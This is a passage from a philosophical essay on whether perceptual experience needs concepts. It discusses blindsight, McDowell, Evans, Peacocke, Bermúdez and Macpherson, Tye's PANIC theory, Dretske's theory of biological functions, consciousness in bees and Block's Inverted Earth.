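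In 2008, the patient T.N., who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides, walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles without help. Phillips cites this somewhat cautiously, because the case is controversial, as evidence that people with blindsight can act spontaneously. The walk isn't enough to show superblindsight, since a person can steer around a box without being able to think or say that it is there.

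Martha Farah observed that perception without awareness always seems to be worse than normal perception. Superblindsight may not exist, either because good access brings experience with it or because any damage that removes experience also ruins access. Phillips could raise his objection even about a real superblindsighter, who would insist that knowing about the X wasn't like seeing it. G.Y. also said he had "feelings" and didn't see, and people still disagree about whether those feelings were visual experiences.

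### Edges that no one experiences as such

Everyone with normal sight also has early visual states that seem to represent things without being experiences. For example, some register changes in light intensity (Marr's zero-crossings) along the edge of a table. If these states have non-conceptual content, they support the argument whatever G.Y. experienced.

In "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), McDowell explains why he allows such states content only in an "as if" sense. He accepts that scientists need to describe parts of the visual system as if they received and interpreted messages. But he thinks that the animal perceives things, not a part of its brain. On this view, the frog's visual system can help the frog notice a fly without itself representing the fly.

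McDowell seems right that the visual system doesn't notice flies, but that doesn't mean its states can't be accurate or inaccurate. Random activity in the retina may cause an early visual state to register a sharp change in intensity where the light is uniform. Calling this an error is natural and helps to explain why the later stages go wrong too. McDowell can reply that the error is also only "as if", but he would then have to say why the explanation works so well if nothing in the visual system is really mistaken.

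His objection is more persuasive if it is about whose content this is. Gunther, for example, requires a non-conceptual state to represent something *for a subject*. When a person's brain registers a change in intensity, that seems to represent nothing to her. The table's edge does appear to her, but she also experiences it. The argument needs a state that represents something to her without her experiencing it, and early vision may not supply one.

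Some states closer to action are better candidates for representation without experience. Schacter describes a patient studied by Melvyn Goodale and colleagues who had great difficulty judging how wide an object was. But when she reached for it, her finger and thumb opened to the right width. Something in her visual system represented the width accurately enough to guide her reach. If she did not experience the width, this was representation without experience, although one could still question whether the patient herself represented the width or only the system that controlled her hand did.

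Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, tries to avoid such difficulties by dividing vision into three stages. The first, *sensation*, registers light and edges. The second, *perception*, turns this into a representation of surfaces and separate objects that the rest of the mind can use. The third, *experience*, is conscious. Müller thinks people with blindsight have perception without experience, as most of us do when we react very quickly to something.

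He places non-conceptual content in perception, and argues for it by asking how an infant could start to see. If her brain received only unstructured signals, she would be like someone trying to decode a television broadcast without knowing that it carried pictures. So she must be born with mechanisms that group signals into edges, surfaces and things, for example by joining neighbouring elements or treating smooth lines as continuous. These mechanisms can't depend on concepts she has learned, because she needs the mechanisms to learn any concepts.

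Müller also points out that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists when you know it is an illusion, so the processes responsible seem to be unaffected by what you know. He concludes that their output can wrongly represent the lines as differing in length without making you believe that they do.

This is a good reason to think that vision has non-conceptual content, but it doesn't show that states with this content are never conscious. The illusion itself suggests that some are conscious, since it consists in how long the lines look to you. Müller reaches a different result partly because he defines experience as both conscious and dependent on concepts and knowledge. On that definition, the infant who sees a blue patch would need concepts to experience it, so the non-conceptual content of her vision could never belong to an experience.

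Müller compares perception to Dretske's thing-awareness and experience to fact-awareness. But Dretske thought that you are conscious of the armadillo on the road before you know what it is. If Dretske was right, thing-awareness and fact-awareness are both conscious, and blindsight patients who experience nothing in their blind field have neither there. Tye and Dretske also need to explain what a blindsight patient's states lack, because they identify experience with a kind of representation. Müller doesn't claim to have an explanation, and says that how perception becomes conscious remains "as mysterious as ever".

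## Whether a creature with no concepts can have experience

Müller's definition of experience requires concepts, so it rules out experience in a creature that has none. Evans reached the same conclusion by argument in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), although he allowed that such a creature could still represent its surroundings. McDowell ties experience to concepts because he thinks experience has to justify our beliefs. Peacocke and Bermúdez reply that animals and infants perceive much as we do without the concepts.

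### Evans's condition on conscious experience

Evans's main example was hearing where a sound comes from. In a loose sense, a state of the auditory system has spatial content if it varies with the direction of the sound. For Evans, the direction means something to the organism only if the state also guides what the organism does, as when a rat swims towards a sound it hears. The rat doesn't need the concept of a direction for this, so the content is non-conceptual.

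Evans denied that this is enough for experience. He thought evolution could have produced creatures like this long before it produced a conscious one. Bermúdez and Macpherson quote him as saying that a perceptual state is a conscious experience only if it "serves as the input to a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system". The subject's thoughts and plans must depend on what the state represents. When they do, Evans says, the person, rather than some part of his brain, receives the information.

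His evidence was blindsight. The patient's guesses show that information about the stimulus reaches his brain, but he can't use it to decide what to do, and he says he sees nothing. Suppose we believe him, although Phillips would not. Bermúdez and Macpherson point out that there are still large gaps between the following claims:

1. Some perceptual states are not experiences, and this explains why they don't feed into the patient's reasoning.
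2. If a creature reasons with concepts, its perceptual states are experiences only if they can feed into that reasoning.
3. In any creature at all, a perceptual state is an experience only if it feeds into a system that reasons with concepts.

Blindsight supports only claim 1. In blindsight, the lack of experience explains the failure to reason, but Evans needs the failure to reason to explain the lack of experience. He also needs claim 3, because claim 2 doesn't apply to a creature without concepts. A blindsight patient can reason but has lost the use of some visual information. An infant with no concepts hasn't lost the use of anything, so we can't infer much about the infant from the patient.

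Bermúdez and Macpherson also object to claim 2 because optical illusions persist when we know better. This objection seems less convincing. Your knowledge can't change how the Müller-Lyer lines look, but you can still reason from how they look, for example when you conclude that you must be looking at the illusion.

Evans also appealed to intuition, writing that "our intuitive concept requires a subject of experience to have thoughts". Bermúdez and Macpherson doubt that ordinary people have any intuitive concept of a "subject of experience", which is a philosopher's phrase. People do ordinarily distinguish thinking from feeling, which suggests that a creature might feel without thinking.

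The intuition that experience requires thought also depends a lot on what counts as a thought. If using information to work out how to get what you want counts, many animals have thoughts, and Beck's hummingbird seems to do this without concepts in Evans's sense. If thoughts have to involve concepts, the intuition is much weaker, since few people would say that a newborn baby must be able to think about her stomach before it can hurt.

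Bermúdez and Macpherson trace Evans's view to Kant, whose influence probably reached him through his teacher P. F. Strawson. Evans distinguished sharply between persons, who reason, and brain mechanisms, which only carry information, and he grouped animals with the mechanisms. But the whole rat swims towards the sound, so it is odd to say that only part of its brain has the information.

They add that nobody thinks healthy animals have blindsight. Researchers have removed visual cortex from monkeys to give them blindsight, which suggests that the monkeys didn't have it before. Evans could answer that monkeys do have thoughts, or that the operation removed only abilities, not experience. If he gave the second answer, his only reason to treat human patients differently would be what they say.

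Evans was writing before Block separated access from phenomenal character, and his condition for experience looks like a demanding version of access. A creature that can't reason with concepts can't use its perceptions as premises in that kind of reasoning. This leaves open whether there is anything it is like for the creature to perceive, and we can't settle that from blindsight if the patient lacks both access and experience.

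### McDowell's argument from reasons

McDowell's argument in *Mind and World* doesn't rely on blindsight:

1. Perceptual experiences give us reasons for our beliefs.
2. Only something with conceptual content can be a reason for a belief.
3. So perceptual experiences have conceptual content.

Premise 1 fits how we talk. If someone asks why you think the dog is in the manger, you can say that you see it there. The American philosopher Donald Davidson rejected the premise because he thought that experiences only cause beliefs, and that only another belief can justify a belief. McDowell replied that this would make our thinking "a frictionless spinning in a void", out of touch with the world.

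He defends premise 2 by arguing that experience couldn't justify beliefs if the world affected us only as a blow on the head does. We might not be to blame for the beliefs that resulted, but we would have no reason to hold them. Hilary Putnam agrees in *Naturalism Realism and Normativity* that confronting "bare presences" can't explain how experiences rationally constrain beliefs. This is a reason to think that experiences must have some kind of content, but premise 2 is the stronger claim that the content must be conceptual.

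Heck replies that, unlike a blow on the head, an experience with non-conceptual content can still be accurate or inaccurate, and can make a belief more probable or conflict with it. If the experience accurately represents the thing ahead as square, then the belief that the thing is square is true.

McDowell thinks such relations aren't enough, because a reason must be something the subject could at least roughly put into words. Otherwise it might explain her belief without being *her* reason for it.

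According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke holds that part of having the concept of a square is being disposed to apply it when experience represents something, non-conceptually, in a certain way. So when a person sees a tile that looks this way and judges it to be square, she is doing what the concept requires. She can also ask whether the tile's look is a good reason for her judgement. Bill Brewer objects that this account doesn't explain how she recognises her experience as a reason, unless Peacocke accepts foundationalism, the view that justified beliefs ultimately rest on some that need no support from other beliefs.

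McDowell complained that only someone who had mastered Peacocke's theory could state a reason of this sort. Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, answers that people can state one much more simply. If asked why she thinks the tile is square, the woman will say, "Because it looks square." She needs the concept of a square to describe her experience this way, but it doesn't follow that she used the concept in having the experience.

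McDowell might argue that an experience can't be someone's reason for judging that a tile is square unless she has the concept of a square, and that this links the experience to the concept. Byrne agrees that she needs the concept, but only because the judgement requires it, whether or not the experience does. He also asks what would be so bad about lacking reasons in McDowell's sense. Perhaps we only have "schmeasons", his word for reliable causal links between the world and our beliefs, and perhaps they are good enough.

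By 2020 Byrne had changed sides and was arguing, on grounds similar to McDowell's, that perception must be conceptual. But his 1996 reply still seems to succeed against the argument as McDowell gave it.

McDowell's argument has a further weakness when the perceiver is an infant. If she can't judge that a patch is blue, she has no such judgement for her experience to justify. Even if McDowell is right about every experience that gives someone a reason for a belief, his conclusion doesn't extend to hers unless every experience must be able to give its subject such a reason. Anyone who thinks that infants have experiences without concepts would reject that premise.

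### Conceptual content that is not propositional

In *Mind and World*, McDowell held that the content of an experience is the sort of thing one can believe, such as that the tile is square. Browning explains in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition* (2019) that McDowell revised this view in response to critics, especially Charles Travis. He now distinguishes the propositional content of judgements, which he calls discursive, from the non-propositional content of experiences, which he calls intuitional.

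McDowell set out the revision in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008). His example is seeing a cardinal, a red American songbird. A birdwatcher may know at a glance that it is a cardinal, but McDowell no longer thinks the concept of a cardinal has to be part of the content of her experience. Someone who can't tell one bird from another could have the same experience. This brings him close to what Dretske says about the gardener and the novice who look at a daffodil.

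He still calls the content conceptual because of its form. The birdwatcher could single out any aspect of what she sees and make a judgement about it, even if she has no word for it yet. So she must be able to think, but she doesn't need a ready-made concept for everything she experiences.

Peacocke also says that we see more than we have concepts for and can go on to make judgements about it. The main remaining disagreement is whether a creature that can't make judgements could have an experience with the same content. McDowell's revision doesn't settle this, because a content may be suitable for judgement even if the creature having the experience never judges anything.

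McDowell's answer comes from Kant, who held that the same mental activity unifies the parts of a judgement and the parts of what we see. If that is right, a creature that can't make judgements couldn't see a bird as one thing with a colour and a shape, at least not in the way we do. But infants expect a solid object to stop a moving screen, which suggests that they already represent the object as one thing. McDowell would have to say that they do this differently from us.

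### What McDowell grants to animals

In *Mind and World*, McDowell accepts that animals are perceptually sensitive to features of their surroundings and can feel pain and fear. But he denies that they have "outer experience" in Kant's sense, which is experience of an objective world that exists independently of the subject's needs.

On McDowell's account, an animal encounters its surroundings as a series of problems and opportunities determined by its biological needs. A cat can see a mouse and pounce on it, but it can't stop to ask whether the thing really is a mouse, or form a view about mice that has nothing to do with catching them. McDowell thinks both of these require concepts.

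That may be true, but there could still be something it is like for the cat to see the mouse. McDowell can't consistently hold that phenomenal character always depends on concepts if he also allows that cats feel pain, since there is surely something it is like to feel pain. When he says that animals lack experience, he means something richer than a state with phenomenal character. So his view of animals conflicts much less than it seems to with the view that they have experiences in Block's sense.

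### Whether blind intuitions are absent

Kant wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that "intuitions without concepts are blind". McDowell takes this to mean that an intuition without concepts wouldn't present us with anything. Robert Hanna and Lucy Allais think that a blind intuition can't give us knowledge by itself but can still present a particular thing, as it does to the man Kant describes who sees a house without knowing what houses are. In *The Myth of the Given and the Grip of the Given*, Hanna quotes Kant's remark that "intuition by no means requires the functions of thinking".

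Conceptualists reply that Kant raises this possibility only to rule it out. He goes on to argue that whatever our senses present to us must fall under certain basic concepts, such as cause and substance. Even if this argument succeeds, it is about human beings. In a letter to Marcus Herz in 1789, Kant imagined himself as an animal without these concepts. His representations could still affect his feelings and desires, he wrote, and he might even be conscious of each one, but he wouldn't know through them that he existed or that they represented an object. This seems to leave room for experience without concepts, although not for the kind that gives knowledge of the world.

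### The argument from animals and infants

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke came to regard animals and infants as the most important reason for believing in non-conceptual content. Bermúdez and others give similar arguments. With the example of a brown tree in green grass, it goes like this:

1. Some animals and infants have perceptual experiences that represent the tree and the grass much as ours do.
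2. They lack the concepts needed to specify what these experiences represent.
3. So the content of their experiences is non-conceptual.
4. We share this content with them.
5. So the content of our own experiences is at least partly non-conceptual.

The argument starts from the claim that animals and infants have experiences, and is supposed to show something about the content of *our* experiences. It can't persuade someone who doubts that a creature without concepts experiences anything. Evans, for example, would reject premise 1.

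Premise 2 depends on a stricter standard for having a concept than the minimal view, on which any thinker that can tell trees from other things has the concept of a tree.

Evolution and child development support the view that human adults share perceptual content with animals and infants. Our eyes and the visual areas of our brains resemble those of monkeys. It would be surprising if the look of a tree changed completely when our ancestors began to reason, or when a child learned to talk. The infants in Skelton's experiment had four colour boundaries that are also common in adult languages, which is some evidence of continuity if the experiment measured perception.

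Crane's example of the child and the scientist who both see a cathode ray tube gives a different reason to think that people with different concepts can see things alike. The reason is that the child can later recognise the tube as the thing she saw before. Crane adds that the two experiences are alike in how they represent the tube, not only in sensation.

This reasoning is harder to apply to early infancy. No adult remembers how a tree looked to them at four months old, so no adult can recognise that it looked the same then. The child and the scientist may also see the tube alike because they share simpler concepts, but an infant with no concepts can't share any with us.

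Matthew Boyle more directly challenges the idea that humans and other animals share the same kind of perception. On his view, reason transforms our perception throughout, and some of the principles that govern reasoning also govern how we perceive. McDowell similarly says that we have the perceptual sensitivity of animals, but in a special form. Boyle contrasts his view with what he calls an additive theory. Many philosophers hold such a theory, thinking of a human being as an animal that can also reason, so that our perception is the same as an animal's and reason only makes use of it.

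A red ball and a blue ball are both coloured, but neither has a layer of plain colour beneath its redness or blueness. In the same way, a woman and a cat may both see a tree without sharing an inner state to which the woman adds her concepts. If so, premise 4 doesn't follow from the fact that both see the tree.

But parts of human vision seem to work the same way whatever we believe. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to people who have measured them, so reasoning doesn't seem to change this part of what they see. Boyle could say that reason changes what perceiving is in a human life, since a person can ask whether to trust how the lines look, but that it needn't change every detail of the look itself. That view is more plausible. It also makes the transformation compatible with humans sharing much perceptual content with other animals, because the lines may look the same to a monkey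 as they do to us, even though we can question how they look.

If Boyle is right in the strongest sense, adult perception has nothing in common with an infant's. Premise 4 is then false, and the argument fails to show that our experiences have non-conceptual content. But premises 1 to 3 are about animals and infants, whose perception has not been transformed by reason, and Boyle has given no grounds for denying that they have experiences. His view therefore defends conceptualism about adults without settling whether creatures without concepts can have experience.

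### The autonomy thesis

An infant who lacks the concept of blue may still have a few other concepts. The autonomy thesis is about the extreme case. It says that a creature with no concepts at all can be in states with non-conceptual content. Peacocke, who gave the thesis its name, argued against it in 1992:

1. A creature's states have genuine spatial content only if it represents its surroundings as at least minimally objective.
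2. To do this, it must build up a picture of how its surroundings are laid out, keep it up to date and recognise a place when it comes back.
3. To do that, it must represent its own changing position among these places.
4. It can't represent its own position without at least a rudimentary concept of itself.
5. So a creature with no concepts can't be in states with genuine spatial content.

A rat that knows where the food is in a maze may take a new route there when someone blocks the old one. It seems to have a picture of the layout, and it must keep track of where it is. Peacocke held in 1992 that it would need a simple version of the concept "I" to do so.

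Bermúdez rejected premise 4 in 1994. He argued that a creature can represent where it is from a non-conceptual point of view, and he and Macpherson support this with the work of the psychologist J. J. Gibson. Gibson noticed that vision provides information about the perceiver as well as about what is in front of her. When you walk forwards, for example, the whole scene flows outwards past you. In 1973 J. R. Lishman and D. N. Lee put people in a room whose walls moved while the floor stayed still, and the people adjusted their posture as if they themselves had moved. They presumably knew they were standing on a solid floor, so their reaction can't have come from a considered thought about their own position.

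A perceiver's own body also looks different from everything else. A tree that fills most of your view can shrink to a dot as you walk away, but your hand can only look a little larger or smaller, because it can't get far from your eyes. A creature can use this difference to tell itself from its surroundings without a concept of itself.

Bermúdez and Macpherson go further and claim that non-conceptual content always involves the perceiver. You can believe that Oslo is north of Rome without thinking about where you are, but when you see a table, you see it at some distance and in some direction from you. Kristina Musholt argues that the experience still needn't represent the perceiver. The table looks near and to the left, and the experience doesn't have to specify whose left it is, because it presents locations relative to only one body. If she is right, the rat may be able to find its way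 without representing itself.

Peacocke was unconvinced by the autonomy thesis in 1994 but accepted it in 2002. By then he agreed that a creature could meet the conditions for spatial content without a first-person concept, or even a first-person notion. This seems right if a concept must be something one can use in inference and combine freely with other concepts. A rat in a maze needs to keep track of its position, but its behaviour there doesn't show that it can use this information for anything except getting around.

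The thesis is only that such a creature is possible. Bermúdez and Macpherson think many such creatures exist, because they hold that all concepts depend on language. On their account, having a concept involves being able to tell good inferences from bad ones, and nobody can do this without being able to give justifications. If we also need to explain what animals do by how they represent the world, then animals have no concepts but do have states with non-conceptual content.

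The less we require for having a concept, the fewer creatures will count as having none. Spelke and Block both credit infants with early concepts of some kind, so even if Block's infants see blue without using a concept of it, they would not test whether a creature with no concepts can have experience. A simpler animal would be a better test, but the simpler the animal, the more likely it is that we can explain its behaviour without saying that it represents anything.

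### From content to experience

The autonomy thesis is about content, and a state can have content without being an experience. Evans accepted the thesis but denied that creatures without concepts have experience. Bermúdez and Macpherson call his position unstable, meaning that he had no good reason for it, not that it is contradictory. Anyone who rejects Evans's condition that experience requires concepts therefore has to say what else makes a state with non-conceptual content an experience.

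Their own suggestion builds on Robert Van Gulick's observation that we usually understand at once what our experiences represent. When we see a chair or a coffee cup, we can immediately connect it with much else that we know. Van Gulick thought this explains why experience is so useful for guiding action, and why blindsight patients don't act on what is in their blind field, where they lack experience.

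Bermúdez and Macpherson point out that recognising a coffee cup takes concepts. They think experience must also be organised in a simpler, more basic way, which infants and animals could share. This organisation brings information together into a single scene and presents things in spatial relation to the perceiver. To reach for the cup, you need to see where it is from where you are, but you don't need to know how many centimetres away it is or that it is a cup. They propose that a perceptual state is an experience when it presents information in a form that can help start and control actions.

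Sleepwalking is a problem for the view that using perception to guide complex actions is enough for experience, as proponents of the view acknowledge. Some people have found their way around, carried out complicated tasks and even driven cars while asleep. If they weren't conscious of what they were doing, they used perception in this way without experience. T.N., who walked around obstacles without a primary visual cortex, may be another example, though we can't be sure that either he or a sleepwalker experiences nothing.

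Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that a sleepwalker's perceptions don't fit together with his mental life before or after the episode. They suggest, only as a sketch, that experience also requires a continuing point of view, which reflects the body's single path through the world. The amnesic patient E.P. shows that this requirement can't be very strict, because he experienced the dot patterns although he couldn't connect them with anything he had seen a few minutes earlier. Requiring perceptions to fit together for only a few seconds would include E.P. and probably most animals, but it might also include a sleepwalker during an episode.

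## Theories on which experience is a kind of non-conceptual content

Michael Tye agrees with Bermúdez and Macpherson that a perceptual state is an experience partly because of the effects it is ready to have. He also makes the bolder claim that there is nothing more to what an experience is like than what it represents. He suggests that if you look at a blue patch and try to attend to your experience of it, you will find only the blue of the patch.

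The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* calls theories that tie consciousness to representation "intentionalist" and contrasts them with "separatist" views. Since not every representation is an experience, an intentionalist must say which ones are. In *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), Tye identified phenomenal character with poised, abstract, non-conceptual, intentional content (PANIC).

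### Tye's four conditions

"Intentional" here means only that a state represents something. According to Tye's *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, visual experiences and beliefs both do this. Tye explains representation in terms of tracking. Roughly, a state represents that something blue is ahead if, under optimal conditions, it would occur when and only when something blue was ahead, and because something blue was ahead.

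This condition excludes sensations with no content, so Tye has to find content for pains and moods. He says that a pain in the leg represents damage there, and that an amputee's phantom pain does so inaccurately. On his view, a vague unease represents a change in the body's overall balance. An uneasy person couldn't say what would make her unease inaccurate, but Tye can answer that she doesn't need concepts for what it represents.

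Tye uses "non-conceptual" in the usual sense. This condition excludes beliefs, and it allows the woman with the paint chips to experience red27.

"Abstract" means that no particular object is part of the content. If someone swaps the orange in front of you for one that looks the same, your experience keeps the same phenomenal character. Tye inferred in 1995 that its content must be the same too, something like an orange-coloured round thing ahead. The requirement that content be abstract excludes thoughts about one particular orange.

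By *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), Tye had come to think that the orange you see is part of the content of your experience. On this view, two oranges that look alike give you experiences with different contents but the same phenomenal character, so he could no longer identify the character with the content. He identified it instead with the qualities you seem to see, such as colour and roundness. In *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?* (2015), Speaks finds this surprising because Tye had done more than anyone to defend the view he now seemed to reject.

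For Tye, a content is poised if it is ready to affect the subject's beliefs and desires directly, meaning that it would do so if the subject paid attention and had the right concepts. This condition excludes early visual states, which affect beliefs only after further processing. It also excludes beliefs, because they already belong to the system that poised states feed into.

### Test cases

| State | Poised | Abstract | Non-conceptual | Intentional | Experience? |
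|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that this cup is blue | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Early visual state that registers an edge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| State behind a blindsight patient's guess | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infant's state when she sees a blue patch | Yes, if she has beliefs or desires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee's state when it sees a blue flower | Yes, if it has beliefs or desires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

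Tye himself gives these verdicts on beliefs, early vision, blindsight and bees. The blindsight patient has no belief about the line until he hears himself guess, so Tye says the state behind the guess isn't poised. If Phillips is right that the patient dimly experiences something, Tye can say a weak or unusual content is poised.

Block's superblindsighter is a harder case, because a state that represents the X in her blind field seems to affect her beliefs directly, yet she reports no experience of it. Tye can reply that the thought just comes to her, without a map of the scene that she could use to form other beliefs, such as how big the X is or what surrounds it. But if she could also answer those questions, Tye would have to say that she was having an experience, even if she denied it.

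The infant doesn't need to have the concept of blue or to represent blue as a category. If the magnet hypothesis is right and she represents only a particular shade, the theory implies that she experiences that shade.

### What it is like to be a honeybee

Tye argued in 2000 that there is something it is like to be a honeybee. He contrasted bees with caterpillars that climb towards the light. Climbing usually brings them to fresh leaves at the top of a tree, but if an experimenter puts the light elsewhere, they stay near it and starve. Tye took this to be a fixed response that involves no beliefs or desires, so he concluded that nothing in the caterpillar is poised to affect them.

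Caterpillars may be less rigid than that. In 2008 Douglas Blackiston and colleagues gave hornworm caterpillars electric shocks together with a smell, and the caterpillars learned to avoid the smell. If this learning is a sign of beliefs, Tye should credit these caterpillars with experience too.

The evidence for bees is much better. About a century ago, Karl von Frisch fed bees on a blue card among grey cards of many shades. When he took the food away, the bees still flew to the blue card, so they had learned its colour and not just its brightness. American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* describes how bees also use a symbolic language of movements to tell one another where things are. A bee at a blue flower can therefore use what it sees to decide where to go next, and perhaps to inform the rest of the hive.

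In *Tense bees and shell-shocked crabs*, Tye (2017) returned to simple animals, this time arguing from their behaviour rather than from his theory. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a mental state is conscious if and only if it is an experience, so a bee can be conscious without being aware of its own mental states.

The tense bees of the title come from a 2011 experiment by Melissa Bateson and colleagues. Bees learned that one mixture of smells came with sugar and another with bitter quinine. The researchers then shook some of them for a minute, much as a badger might shake a hive. The shaken bees were more likely than the others to refuse the mixture that had come with quinine and a new mixture similar to it. Anxious people likewise tend to expect the worst when a sign is ambiguous.

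Tye argues that we are entitled to believe that bees and crabs are conscious because they appear to be, and that it would be ad hoc to suppose that they only appear to feel pain. In the *Interview with Michael Tye about invertebrate consciousness*, the interviewer objects that these animals have far fewer neurons than we do (a bee has about a million, a human about 86 billion) and need to economise, so perhaps bees produce the behaviour without the feeling.

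This objection assumes that experience requires more neurons than those that let the bee perceive and choose. If Tye's theory is right, experience doesn't require more, because a bee with poised, non-conceptual content already has experience. But someone who doubts the theory could say that bees have a natural form of blindsight. Bees that expect the worst after being shaken may only be in a state that makes them more cautious.

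### Dretske's theory of biological functions

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske gave a teleological theory of representation, on which a system represents a property if it has the function of indicating that property.

Dretske distinguishes experiences from beliefs by where their functions come from. Our sensory states have the function of indicating colours, shapes and so on because indicating these things helped our ancestors survive. Beliefs get their functions through learning during an individual's life.

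Dretske illustrates this with a speedometer that responds to how fast a car's axle turns. Suppose the tyres measure 2 metres round and the axle turns 750 times a minute. The car travels 1,500 metres a minute, or 90 kilometres an hour, so the owner writes "90" beside the pointer. If she fits tyres that measure 2.2 metres round, the same rate of turning means 99 kilometres an hour, and she has to change the label. The pointer's position still indicates the same rate of turning, as its maker intended, but it now has the acquired function of indicating a different speed.

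According to Dretske, a daffodil looks the same to a gardener and a novice because evolution gave both of them states that indicate its colour and shape. Only the gardener has learned that things with that look are daffodils.

An evolved function can't be enough for experience. Sensors in your arteries have the function of indicating your blood pressure, but you feel nothing when they do. So Dretske adds that an experience must supply information to a system that can learn to use it to control behaviour. This requirement plays much the same part in his theory as "poised" does in Tye's.

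Bees learn, so they meet this condition easily. But sea slugs do too, since they can learn to pull in their gills at a light touch if experimenters pair the touch with a shock. If this is the kind of learning Dretske's theory requires, he may have to accept that sea slugs have experiences.

### Speedometers and accidental duplicates

Dretske's theory implies that a speedometer has no experience, because its function comes from the purposes of the people who made it. The same is true of any instrument whose makers decided what it should indicate, however complicated. A speedometer also has nothing that could learn from what the pointer shows, so one can agree that it has no experience without thinking that evolution matters.

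A better test of whether evolution matters is a creature just like us but with no evolutionary history. In Davidson's 1987 example, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and seems to enjoy his dinner.

Dretske accepts that Swampman experiences nothing. No ancestor of his ever survived by seeing colours, so his visual states have no function of indicating them. Dretske compares him to a chance copy of a car. The copy has a needle that doesn't move when you fill the tank, which in an ordinary car would mean the fuel gauge was broken. He says the copy's needle isn't broken, because it never acquired the function of indicating fuel.

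Most people find it hard to believe that experience depends on evolutionary history. If Swampman burns his hand, he will scream and pull it away, and his brain will do what Davidson's would have done. If he has children and natural selection acts on their descendants, Dretske also has to say that experience begins at some generation, even though the later brains may work just as the earlier ones did. Dretske would answer that our intuitions about such an extraordinary case are a poor guide. Perhaps they are, but he needs a strong independent reason to think that a pain you feel now depends on what happened to your ancestors.

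Tye can avoid this result because he explains representation by what a state would track under optimal conditions. In creatures that evolved, conditions are optimal when the senses work as they evolved to. For an accidental duplicate, Tye says, conditions are optimal when what the duplicate tracks allows it to meet its needs. So Swampman can represent and experience blue as soon as he looks at the sky.

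### Whether experience needs beliefs

Tye's theory does seem to exclude some creatures that may well have experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats beliefs and desires as the standard examples of states with conceptual content. If that is right, there is a simple argument against Tye:

1. A state is an experience only if it is ready to affect the subject's beliefs or desires.
2. Only a creature with concepts has beliefs or desires.
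3. So only a creature with concepts has experiences.

Evans reached the same conclusion. Tye allows that an infant can experience blue without the concept of blue, but the argument implies that she must have other concepts, and that a newborn with none wouldn't even feel hungry.

Tye might point out that a poised state need only be one that would affect beliefs if the creature had the right concepts. But the states of a creature with no system for forming beliefs aren't in a position to affect beliefs. If it were enough that a state would affect beliefs once someone added such a system, the state of the bent metal strip in a thermostat might also be poised.

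Tye credits simple animals such as bees with beliefs and desires. Whether this means they have concepts depends on how much having a concept requires. On the minimal view, a bee that has beliefs and can pick out blue cards has the concept of blue, so it can't be an example of a creature that experiences blue without the concept.

Bermúdez and Macpherson set a much higher standard for having concepts, which only creatures with language can meet. If they are right, a bee's beliefs involve no concepts, so premise 2 is false and the argument fails. But then Tye can't say that beliefs in general differ from experiences in being conceptual.

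A definition between these two treats a concept as something one can use in inference and recombine with other concepts. Bees may have a few concepts in this sense. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a maze past a coloured sign and then take the branch marked with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with patterns of stripes, the bees still tended to choose the matching branch. They had apparently learned something about sameness that they could apply to new signs.

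On this standard Tye can keep his verdict on bees, but his theory still rules out experience in any creature without concepts. He could avoid this by requiring only that an experience be ready to guide flexible, goal-directed action. That would bring him close to Bermúdez and Macpherson's proposal, and he would then have to explain why sleepwalkers don't seem to be conscious of what they do.

*The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* goes further and argues that conscious visual experiences are themselves conceptual. It relies on the functionalist idea that a mental state is defined by its relations to many others, and on Goodale and Milner's hypothesis that we have one visual system for recognising things and another for guiding movement. If conscious seeing belongs to the recognition system, its links with concepts may be part of what makes it the state it is. Tye can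 reply that a state may have the function of providing input to a system that uses concepts, even if the state itself uses none.

Beliefs also seem to come in degrees. There may be no sharp line between a fixed response to light and a simple belief about where food is, and so none between states that are poised and states that aren't. Tye now thinks this refutes theories like his old one. According to Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, he argues that a state can't be borderline conscious, whereas every plausible physical or functional account of consciousness is vague. He has therefore given up on reducing consciousness to anything else and attributes a basic form of it to the smallest parts of matter. He still holds that what a state represents determines what the experience is like.

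### Byrne's doubt about "non-conceptual"

Byrne questions whether the non-conceptual part of Tye's theory helps to explain consciousness at all. In each of the test cases above, the requirement that a state be poised is enough to classify it correctly. Beliefs are not poised, so Tye doesn't need a further condition to exclude them. Early visual states are non-conceptual if they represent anything, but this doesn't make them experiences.

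Heck's distinction between states and contents also raises a problem for Tye. Block says that non-conceptual content "is not a kind of content". If he is right, an experience and a belief can have the same content and differ only in the role of the state. Phenomenal character then can't be a special kind of content, because the belief has no such character.

Tye can answer that beliefs have a different kind of content from experiences. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus, so what she believes seems to depend on how she thinks of the planet. Many philosophers accept this, but Stalnaker doesn't. An experience, by contrast, might represent only colours, shapes and places, without any way of thinking about them.

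Tye could also concede that being non-conceptual isn't what makes a state conscious. Experience would still be non-conceptual, which would explain why we can see more shades than we can think about. He could keep his theory, but most of its explanation of consciousness would then depend on what "poised" means.

### Block's cases of the same content with a different character

Block's objection applies to any theory on which content fixes phenomenal character. In 1990 he imagined Inverted Earth, a planet where everything has the opposite colour. The sky there is yellow and the grass is red, but people call the sky "blue" and the grass "green". Scientists kidnap you while you are unconscious, put colour-reversing lenses in your eyes, and take you there. When you wake up, you notice no difference.

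At first you misrepresent the yellow sky as blue. Block argues that after fifty years your words and visual states are tied to the colours around you, so you represent the sky as yellow, as the natives do. Yet it still looks to you as the sky did at home, while to the natives it looks the way yellow things used to look to you. Your experience and theirs would then have the same content but different phenomenal characters.

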